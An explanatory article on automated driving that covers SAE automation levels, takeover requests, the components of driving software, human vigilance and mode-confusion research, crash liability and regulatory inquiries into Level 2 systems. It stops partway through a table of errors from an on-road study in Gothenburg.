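# Handing control back to drivers and combining AI components safely in automated vehicles

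## Who drives at each level of automation, and what the system is made of

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does part or all of the driving on a sustained basis, for some or all of a trip. In many of these vehicles, a person still drives part of the way, so control has to pass between the person and the software while the vehicle is moving. Different teams, sometimes at different companies, write the software's components, and each component uses the output of another.

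Most of the terms for describing how drivers and automated systems divide the driving come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. Engineers usually call the standard J3016. It classifies systems but sets no safety requirements, so a level number does not indicate how well a car drives.

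### The driving task and the conditions for it

The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road, all in real time. SAE International also includes planning manoeuvres and using the lights, horn and indicators. The task excludes choosing the destination and departure time, as well as any function that intervenes only for a moment. A car that brakes once to avoid a collision has not taken over the driving task, because the driver's role does not change.

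A system at Levels 1 to 4 is designed to do its share of the driving only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions chosen by the manufacturer. One of the standard's examples is a feature that works only on access-controlled motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. All of these conditions must hold at once, so heavy rain alone can put the car outside its domain.

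### Who must notice, and who must act

J3016 defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation without a limited domain). Handing over control matters most at Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must notice that something is wrong and who must act.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but it recognises only some of the objects and events on the road. The human must supervise constantly and intervene immediately when needed, whether or not the car has given an alert.

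At Level 3 the car performs the entire driving task within its domain, and the human may look away. The car must detect when it is about to leave its domain or has a fault, and issue a takeover request, which J3016 calls a "request to intervene". The human must then act, but does not have to monitor the car beforehand. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can hear without having watched it. The car does not have to detect an evident mechanical failure, such as a tyre blow-out that drags it to one side, so the human should respond to one even if no request comes.

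A Level 3 car has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the driver to take over. It must therefore handle every situation that is both urgent and dangerous by itself and hand over afterwards, according to an interview about the standard in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). For example, the car has to respond by itself if a lorry ahead brakes hard.

At Level 4 the car detects when it cannot continue and reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without human help. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. A Level 4 motorway feature can still prompt that passenger to drive as the exit approaches, which makes it look like Level 3 to them. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes trips on which you must drive if prompted in order to maintain safety from trips on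 which you must drive if prompted in order to reach your destination. Only the second kind of prompt fits Level 4.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and controls speed | Car | Car | Car |
| Watches the road and responds | Human, with limited help from the car | Car | Car |
| Must notice that the system cannot continue | Human | Car; human too for evident mechanical failures | Car |
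| Must act when it cannot | Human, immediately | Human, after a takeover request | Car |
| Person in the driver's seat | Driver | Standby driver | Passenger |

Some Level 3 cars can pull onto the hard shoulder by themselves when there is one. They remain Level 3 unless they can reach a minimal risk condition whenever their domain requires it.

Automation levels describe roles. The manufacturer assigns the levels, and no test can measure them. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is therefore still the standby driver, despite being unable to fill that role. The level applies to the feature in use, and one car can have several features at different levels, so the same person may switch from driver to standby driver and back within an hour.

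### The chain of components

The conventional design splits the driving task into steps. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes much the same sequence but adds localization, which works out where the car is on a map.

| Component | Takes in | Passes on | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser and radio reflections, the car's own motion | Images, 3D points, distances and speeds | Sensor hardware and signal processing |
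| Perception | Sensor data | Objects with type, position and speed; lanes; traffic lights | Largely learned |
| Prediction | Objects and their recent paths | Likely paths over the next few seconds | From constant-speed formulas to learned models |
| Planning | Predicted paths, map, route, the car's position | A trajectory: where the car should be at each moment | Often rules and search; sometimes learned |
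| Control | The trajectory | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Usually conventional feedback control |

"Learned" means that developers fit a neural network to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Real systems mix learned and hand-written components. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* shows the layered, rule-based design of Autoware, an open-source driving system in which a user can replace one component, such as localization, and keep the others. Many of its perception components are learned, including those that find objects in lidar data, according to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*. Autoware also offers a learned planner as an option.

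Automated vehicles usually combine several kinds of sensor because each measures something different. Waymo, which runs Level 4 taxis, explains its choice of sensors in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar measures distance with laser light and supplies the 3D shape of the scene. Cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The perception system then has to merge their data into one description of the road.

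Each step also discards information. A perception component typically reduces a pedestrian to a box and a label, as Kapse points out, and the planner never receives the rest of the scene. Errors pass from one step to the next, so if perception misreads a red light as green, even a planner that works perfectly will plan to drive through it.

Delay adds up along the chain as well. Kapse cites a limit of 90 milliseconds for producing a control command when driving in a city at 40 km/h. In that time the car travels 1 metre, or 3 metres at 120 km/h, before the brakes begin to act.

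### What end-to-end learning removes

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines end-to-end driving as training the whole path from inputs to driving output toward one final objective, the car's action or trajectory. Developers compare the output with a target, such as what a human driver did, and use the difference to correct the entire network, back to the layers that take in raw sensor data. In the conventional chain, a team might instead train perception to score well at detecting objects, although that score is only weakly related to good planning. Guan and colleagues see end-to-end learning as a response to the brittle interfaces between such separately trained parts.

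Many end-to-end systems still compute maps, objects or predicted paths as intermediate steps, but developers train those parts to improve the driving plan. The least structured systems are single networks with no explicit traffic-light or lane detector. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, from 2024, as one network that runs from camera input to the car's actuators and replaces thousands of lines of hand-written code. The British company Wayve also trains a single model for the entire task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The same article quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the older approach was "so much easier to debug".

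Waymo has chosen a design between the two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes model parts that exchange learned numerical representations, which carry more information than a list of boxes. These parts also produce explicit objects and road elements that engineers and other software can check. A separate layer then tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

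End-to-end learning removes the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning, but others remain. Sensors still feed the network, and if the network outputs a trajectory, a controller still has to follow it. An independent checker such as Waymo's adds a new boundary.

Tesla's system can perform nearly all of the driving task in a city, but it is Level 2 because the driver must watch throughout and take over instantly when needed. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the industry calls such products "L2++". J3016 has no such category, and the driver has the same responsibilities as in any other Level 2 vehicle.

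### Functions that switch on separately

Buyers often experience several systems as one. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a well-documented example, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described its functions one by one in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has set and slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Together they make up BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 feature. A driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to estimate, from gaze and head position, whether the driver is watching the road. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes on its own when it predicts an imminent collision and the driver has not responded, or adds force when the driver brakes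 too gently. The driver can switch it off after starting the car, and BlueCruise will still run.

These functions share sensors but apply different tests to the data, so one function can treat an object as an obstacle when another does not. In the Mach-E, radar alone can trigger a collision warning for a moving object, while emergency braking needs high confidence from radar and camera together. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges.

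Another company supplies the Mach-E's detailed map data. When the map and the camera give different speed limits, the car's speed-limit function uses the camera's. Somebody has to write a rule like this for every pair of components that can conflict.

### One motorway trip

In this invented example, a car has a Level 3 motorway feature. Its domain is dry motorway with visible lane lines, at up to 90 km/h. All the figures in the example are also invented.

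The driver joins the motorway under manual control. Once localization has matched the car's position to the map and perception has confirmed the lane lines, a light on the steering wheel shows that the feature is available. She presses a button to transfer the driving task to the system. This is the first point of interaction between human and machine, and she has to know that the transfer has happened. If the press did not register and she picks up a book anyway, she is in mode confusion, a false belief about which system is active or who must do what.

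The feature engages, and for the next twenty minutes the interactions are mainly between components. When a van cuts in, radar measures its distance and closing speed, the camera labels it a van, and the perception system has to match the two to a single object. The prediction system projects the van's path into the lane, the planning system opens a gap, and the control system turns the new trajectory into brake pressure. This car's emergency braking system, which comes from another supplier, tracks the same van using its own threshold and can command the same brakes, so the engineers must have decided in advance which command takes priority. A camera in the cabin checks that the driver is awake, so she is also interacting with the system, though she may not be aware of it.

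Then the lane lines fade for a short stretch. The car continues by using the map and the path of the vehicle in front, as a Level 3 feature does in one J3016 example. A few kilometres on, the lines disappear again and do not return. Perception must pass its falling confidence to the component that checks the domain, which must use it to issue a takeover request early enough to be useful.

The request sounds 10 seconds before the car can no longer cope, and this period is the time budget. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, the car covers 250 metres in that time. The driver looks up, finds the wheel and makes her first deliberate steering input after 4 seconds, which is her takeover time. The car has by then travelled 100 metres. The handover is complete when the car releases the steering and she is driving again. She has 150 metres left to make sense of the road.

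With a Level 2 feature, she would have had to notice for herself that the lines had disappeared. She could have kept reading with a Level 4 feature, and the car would have stopped itself.

### The two problems

People are bad at standing by to take control. The driver in the example had nothing to do for twenty minutes, then had seconds to work out where she was, what the traffic around her was doing and what the car could not handle. Better automation may not make this easier, because it gives drivers longer idle stretches and less practice at driving.

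The other problem is that components can each pass their own tests and still be unsafe together, because those tests may not cover how the components interact. The two problems also make each other worse. If the perception component's warning about the lane lines reaches the next component 3 seconds late, the driver has only 7 seconds to take over instead of 10.

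## Choosing what to ask of the human: supervise, stand by or ride

A design team has to decide early whether the person in the driver's seat will supervise constantly (Level 2), stand by to drive on request (Level 3) or ride as a passenger (Level 4). Each role has serious advocates, and responsibility for a crash differs among them. The choice also determines much of the later engineering, because a car that cannot rely on a human needs its own way of stopping safely.

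### The tasks that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on people in automated systems, Bainbridge (1983) drew on industrial process control to observe that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and she argued that automation leaves people badly prepared for both.

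Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A once experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting and then waiting to see what happens. Something has usually gone wrong when a takeover is needed, so the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator must also know what state the process is in, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

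Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, going back to Mackworth's work in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm must detect rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. She also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that decides faster than a person can and uses more information, because nobody can check its decisions in real time and the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable.

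Operators of reliable automation get very little practice, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, but car buyers rarely receive any training.

Drivers, however, have more to look at than people monitoring a steady industrial process, so researchers have tested drivers' vigilance directly. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly, and they rated the task as demanding and stressful. Rice Magazine described a similar experiment, co-authored by the psychologist Pat DeLucia, in which participants had to tell dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. Their accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes their success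 rate was at best about 88%, so shorter periods of supervision would not have fully solved the problem.

People in a simulator might be careless because they know that they cannot get hurt. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues studied drivers on real roads in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. Participants drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without the Level 2 system, while responding to a detection task. Their performance on the task declined more over time with the automation on. Responding to an experimenter's signal differs from spotting a stopped lorry, but the result agrees with the simulator work.

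### Supervising: the case and the evidence

There is still a good argument for supervision, provided the driver keeps supervising. A person and a machine tend to fail in different ways, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Continuous control by the machine may also stop dangerous situations from developing. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control kept longer gaps and braked harshly less often.

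The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study whether drivers do this. For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the researchers lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that warns drivers who keep their hands off the wheel for too long. In video of motorway driving, analysts coded every "visual-manual" activity, such as using a phone, pressing buttons, eating or reaching for something. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

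| Share of driving time with visual-manual activity | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The twenty earlier drivers were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second half of the trial, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. From the start, the nine later drivers were busy with something else for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist.

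These percentages rest on very little driving. The 24.7% for the ten drivers between the updates comes from a combined 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use in the last two weeks. The nine later drivers supplied about 26 of the trial's 31.5 hours with the system on, so their figures are the most reliable. But the researchers had also trained them differently, with more emphasis on the system's benefits, and they drove more than twice as much as either other group. The trial therefore cannot show whether the new software made them more distracted. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that long exposure to roads where the system works well may explain their distraction.

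The evidence is less clear on whether distraction causes crashes. Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 17 US states to compare vehicles that had Level 2 systems with similar vehicles that had only crash-avoidance features. Those features include automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts. She looked at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, where Level 2 should help most.

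BMWs from 2013 to 2017 with Level 2 systems had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes per mile than those with lane departure prevention alone. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 did better on motorways, with about a quarter fewer rear-end crashes and about a quarter fewer lane-departure crashes. But the same Rogues also had 43% fewer rear-end crashes and 31% fewer lane-departure crashes on roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less. Since drivers seldom use the system on those roads, the benefit probably has another cause, such as better headlights or more careful buyers.

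Cicchino concluded that there is no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents more crashes than crash-avoidance features already do. Collision warning with emergency braking, by contrast, roughly halved the Rogue's rear-end crashes on motorways. Level 2 may still have a benefit that she could not detect, because she did not know when drivers had it switched on and the crash counts were small. Her result also does not show that Level 2 made these cars more dangerous, despite the distraction in the Volvo trial.

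### Watching the hazard and not acting

A driver can watch the road and still fail to supervise the automation. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses two of those experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail.

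Each driver supervised a car that behaved like a highly reliable Level 2 vehicle. A safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate the automation. The researchers had told the drivers to intervene whenever necessary, such as for an object in the lane. For 30 minutes the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without trouble. Then the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres away. The drivers had roughly 3 seconds to react, and their car neither braked nor warned them.

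Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where the researchers required it, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Some hit the object without touching the wheel. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no differently from the rest. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed.

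The researchers asked drivers about trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. A soft obstacle on a test track, with two staff members in the back seat, may also have made drivers more willing to wait and see than they would be on a public road. Still, the study found a failure that attention warnings cannot fully correct. Many of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road too little earlier in the drive, which a camera could have detected, but at the decisive moment they were looking in the right place and misjudged what the car would do. Victor and colleagues recommend either designing the car so that it does not rely on the driver, or making it unmistakable that the driver leads and the car assists.

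### Newer systems and their safety figures

Makers can fairly reply that supervised systems have improved since then, and Cicchino notes that she studied early designs. Ford says that drivers have covered more than 500 million miles with BlueCruise (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes*). Tesla has repeatedly said that its Full Self-Driving (FSD) is far safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the statistics behind that claim misleading and incomplete in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

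Judging safety from a mileage total such as Ford's also requires a count of crashes and a fair comparison. Fair comparisons are hard to make, partly because motorways are safer than other roads. By Cicchino's figures, US interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. A system used only on interstates would therefore show 2.6 (26/10) times as many miles between crashes as the national average, even if it had no effect on safety. Cicchino reports that another researcher, Noah Goodall, adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller difference between the crash rates with and without Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, than Tesla had reported.

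FSD also drives in cities, so road type should distort its figures less. But any crash rate for a supervised car measures the car and the driver together. It leaves out mistakes that the driver corrects in time, and if the driver switches the system off before a difficult junction, some of the riskiest driving counts as manual.

Better software does not guarantee that a car and its driver will be safer together. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and its driver misses one in 1,000 of these mistakes, so they crash once every million kilometres. An improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 km, but its driver has come to trust it and misses one in 50, so they crash every 500,000 km, twice as often. Real drivers may not relax that much. If mistakes became rare enough, even a driver who missed all of them would seldom crash, but the car would then hardly need a supervisor.

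### Who answers for a supervised car

At Level 2 the driver is responsible for the driving, and manufacturers' manuals emphasise this. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* argues that any judgement of blame should consider what the driver was able to do, since supervising for a long time weakens the ability to take back control.

A US jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, while the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot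 on roads it was not designed for.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal. One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but it means a maker cannot assume that saying "the driver is responsible" will protect it, even when the driver was plainly careless.

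### Standing by

Level 3 fits Bainbridge's argument better because the car does the monitoring and an alarm alerts the driver, much as she recommended. The case for having the driver stand by is strongest when the car can recognise its limits early.

Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, drew on four experiments on a test track and public roads in which researchers simulated the automation. When the car issued a takeover request before the obstacle scenario that so many supervising drivers had failed to handle, nobody crashed. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor driving after automation that earlier simulator studies had reported. However, the comparison favours Level 3 in one respect, because a car can issue a request in advance only if it detects the problem, and the supervised car in the earlier experiments had failed to detect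 the obstacle.

The standby driver has to stay awake, know which mode the car is in, and resume a skilled task within seconds. The plant operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves a quarter of an hour or more to catch up. A traffic scene is quicker to read than the state of a chemical process, but a few seconds is not much time for someone who has been answering email.

Experience may not keep people cautious either. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), participants completed three drives in a Level 3 simulator. They sensibly trusted the car less and watched the road more when the driving was riskier. Their trust dropped immediately after an automation failure but then recovered fully.

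At Level 3, responsibility has to transfer along with control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as passed, provides one example. It protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, generally until the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. The length of this time budget therefore determines when a person who has not yet taken control becomes legally responsible for the car.

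### Riding

Bainbridge also offered a rule for choosing between human and automatic responses to a failure. The system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. People can handle failures that give them several minutes to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds, with no warning, need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. She wrote that designers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

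Many dangerous situations on a motorway develop within seconds. Under her rule, the car should deal with them by itself, which is the best argument for making the person a passenger. General Motors (GM) now makes a similar argument. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, who once led Tesla's Autopilot programme, says a gap separates systems that need a ready human from those that do not. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that GM intends to skip that gap.

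With no driver to take over, the manufacturer has to provide for everything a driver would have done in an emergency. GM's test vehicles therefore carry duplicate steering, braking and 12-volt power. Operators of driverless taxis also employ remote staff. The operational design domain is usually smaller, because the car may drive only where it can always reach a minimal risk condition. Human error also remains a risk without a driver. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of trouble in operation.

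When nobody in the car is driving, responsibility moves to the companies that build and run it. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so its occupants cannot take over. The same day, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some of those standards do not apply to such a car.

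### The market in late 2026

Supervision remains the usual choice. More than half of new vehicle series in the US already offered Level 2 in 2023, according to Cicchino, and manufacturers are still launching new versions. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic, in Germany in 2022. Its next US system, Hands-Free Highway Assist, works at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on approved roads but requires more of the driver, who has to supervise it. Selected customers in California can try it from December 2026, and it will be available in the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

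GM plans to let drivers look away on motorways from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ. Ford has announced its first eyes-off system for the same year. Earlier reports called GM's system Level 3, but Anderson said in October 2026, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." The system will be Level 4 only if it can always reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

China is moving towards Level 3 through permits for particular models. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two, a Changan and an Arcfox, for use on designated roads. Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars there in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*.

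Tesla has taken supervision furthest. In October 2024 NHTSA began to assess how well its FSD system detects and responds to reduced visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded that inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, citing nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers more than 3 million vehicles, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. One of the agency's concerns is whether the system warns the driver when it cannot see well. A driver who expects such a warning and does not get it is in much the same position as Victor's drivers.

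A separate NHTSA inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and concerns behaviour such as driving through red lights. NHTSA (2025) formally asked Tesla for information in December. According to Electrek, by March 2026 the inquiry covered 58 incidents and the agency was also looking into how Tesla reports crashes. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect.

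Reports of fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation and killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three others from federal filings. A record that the system was on does not show whether the car made a mistake, whether the driver could have corrected it, or whether another road user caused the crash. Redactions in the federal records make this harder for outsiders to determine.

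## Showing the driver who is in control

Many new cars offer both manual driving and Level 2, and a few add Level 3. Each change of mode changes the driver's duties, while the seat, the wheel and the view of the road stay the same. A driver who mistakes one mode for another, an error called mode confusion, may stop supervising a car that needs it or let go of the wheel when the car is not steering.

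### Mode errors in the cockpit

Researchers first studied mode errors in simple computer programs such as word processors. The psychologist Donald Norman said that such errors can be caused by having people do something one way in one mode and a different way in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, extended the idea to airliners. They pointed out that a mode error requires both that the person has lost track of the mode and that the same input to the machine has different effects in different modes.

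They give the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude during the approach. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, this input also activated "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. He probably did not expect a mode change, so he had little reason to check for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

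Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was still controlling the engines. Some of them could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but had not applied it in time. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

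Unlike a word processor, which changes mode only when its user does something, the aircraft's automation could also change mode by itself, for example on reaching a set altitude. A pilot could therefore make a mistake by doing nothing. Cars can also change mode by themselves. Lane centering, for example, can switch off when the lane markings fade, even though the driver has not touched anything.

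### How drivers get it wrong

A driver may believe the automation is on when it is off. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) cites an on-road study by Wilson and colleagues in which some drivers did not realize the automation was off until the car failed to slow down as they expected.

Other drivers know that the system is on but overestimate what it can do, like those on Volvo's test track who watched their car drive into an obstacle. Some owners hold similar beliefs about cars they use every week. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a study for the IIHS, found that 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought their Level 2 system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although both systems required hands on the wheel.

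Drivers also switch systems off without meaning to. When NHTSA closed its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, it had identified 467 relevant crashes. In 111 of them (24%), the car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. The data don't include what each driver believed, but a driver who disengages Autosteer by accident may not realize they need to steer.

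Some owners do not know their car has driver-assistance functions. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. About 17% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29% wrongly believed it lacked lane keeping.

### A table of transitions

A designer can find many of these traps on paper by listing what each driver action does in each mode. In this invented example, one button on the steering wheel turns the automation on and off. It starts Level 3 if a light shows that Level 3 is available, and Level 2 otherwise. "Light steering" means moving the car within its lane, and "firm steering" means overpowering the car's own steering.

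| Mode before | Driver's action | Mode after | Who is then responsible | Would two reasonable drivers expect different results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Brake or any steering | Manual | Driver, for everything | No |
| Manual | Button | Level 3 if available, otherwise Level 2 | Level 3: car. Level 2: driver, as supervisor | **Yes**: which mode has started? |
| Level 2 | Brake | Manual | Driver, for everything | **Yes**: does the car still steer? |
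| Level 2 | Light steering | Level 2 | Driver, as supervisor | **Yes**: has lane centering switched off? |
| Level 2 | Firm steering | Cruise control only | Driver, who also steers; car controls speed | **Yes**: who controls speed? |
| Level 2 | Button | Manual | Driver, for everything | **Yes**, if the Level 3 light is on: the press might seem to select Level 3 |
| Level 3 | Brake | Manual | Driver, for everything | **Yes**: does the car still steer? |
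| Level 3 | Light steering | Level 3 | Car | **Yes**: has the driver taken over? |
| Level 3 | Firm steering | Manual | Driver, for everything | **Yes**: does the car still control speed? |
| Level 3 | Button | Manual | Driver, for everything | **Yes**: manual or Level 2? |

Each rule is defensible on its own, but people could reasonably disagree with all of them except the one in the first row, braking or steering in manual driving. The table also includes a fourth mode, cruise control without lane centering, which is missing from the list of three modes. A complete table would also include the changes that the car makes by itself.

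Some of these mistakes are more dangerous than others. Suppose the driver brakes in Level 3 to let a lorry merge, then lets go of the wheel, wrongly expecting the car to keep steering. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), a car pointing one degree off its lane's direction moves sideways at 0.44 metres per second (25 × sin 1°). If it starts 0.9 metres from the lane line, it crosses the line in about 2 seconds.

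### What drivers expect when they intervene

Researchers at Delft University of Technology put many of the same questions to the public. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, mostly in the US and Britain. Respondents read descriptions of Level 2 and Level 3 driving, imagined an intervention, and chose whether the driver or the car would then mainly control speed, distance and steering.

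| Driver's action | Expect the driver to control speed: Level 2 | Level 3 | Expect the driver to steer: Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87% | 83% | 77% | 52% |
| Turns the wheel to override the car | 46% | 43% | 94% | 85% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 82% | 44% | 41% |

Most people expected to take over whichever control they had just used. They split almost evenly on whether turning the wheel also gave them control of speed, and on who would steer after they pressed the accelerator. Very few chose "I don't know", so uncertainty alone does not explain the disagreement.

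The most worrying answers were about braking in Level 3. Nearly half of respondents thought the car would keep steering, and 34% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel. In the invented car, those drivers would drift out of their lane. Takeover requests were much clearer, since fewer than 10% thought the car would keep any of the controls after one.

Kim and colleagues then compared the Level 2 answers with the owner's manuals of nine brands. All nine switch off cruise control when the driver brakes, as most respondents expected. When the driver turns the wheel, only five switch off the steering assistance. All nine keep controlling speed, contrary to what about half of respondents expected. Brands also differ on whether braking switches off the steering assistance, so what a driver correctly learned in one car may be wrong in another.

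The survey measured what people said about written scenarios, and only 229 of the 838 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Some apparent mistakes may also come from the survey's wording. In many cars, lane keeping gives only gentle help, so a respondent could reasonably answer that the driver "mainly" steers even while it is on.

### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

In the on-road study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people drove a modified Volvo XC90 with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a city highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. In Level 3, a driver hidden in the back seat drove the car, and a second hidden researcher controlled the display. All 16 participants regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers explained both systems to them beforehand. Each person drove for about 45 minutes, including two stretches of about 20 minutes, each with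 a different display design. In each direction, Level 3 was available four times, for about 8 minutes in total.

| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 unintentionally | 6 | 3 |
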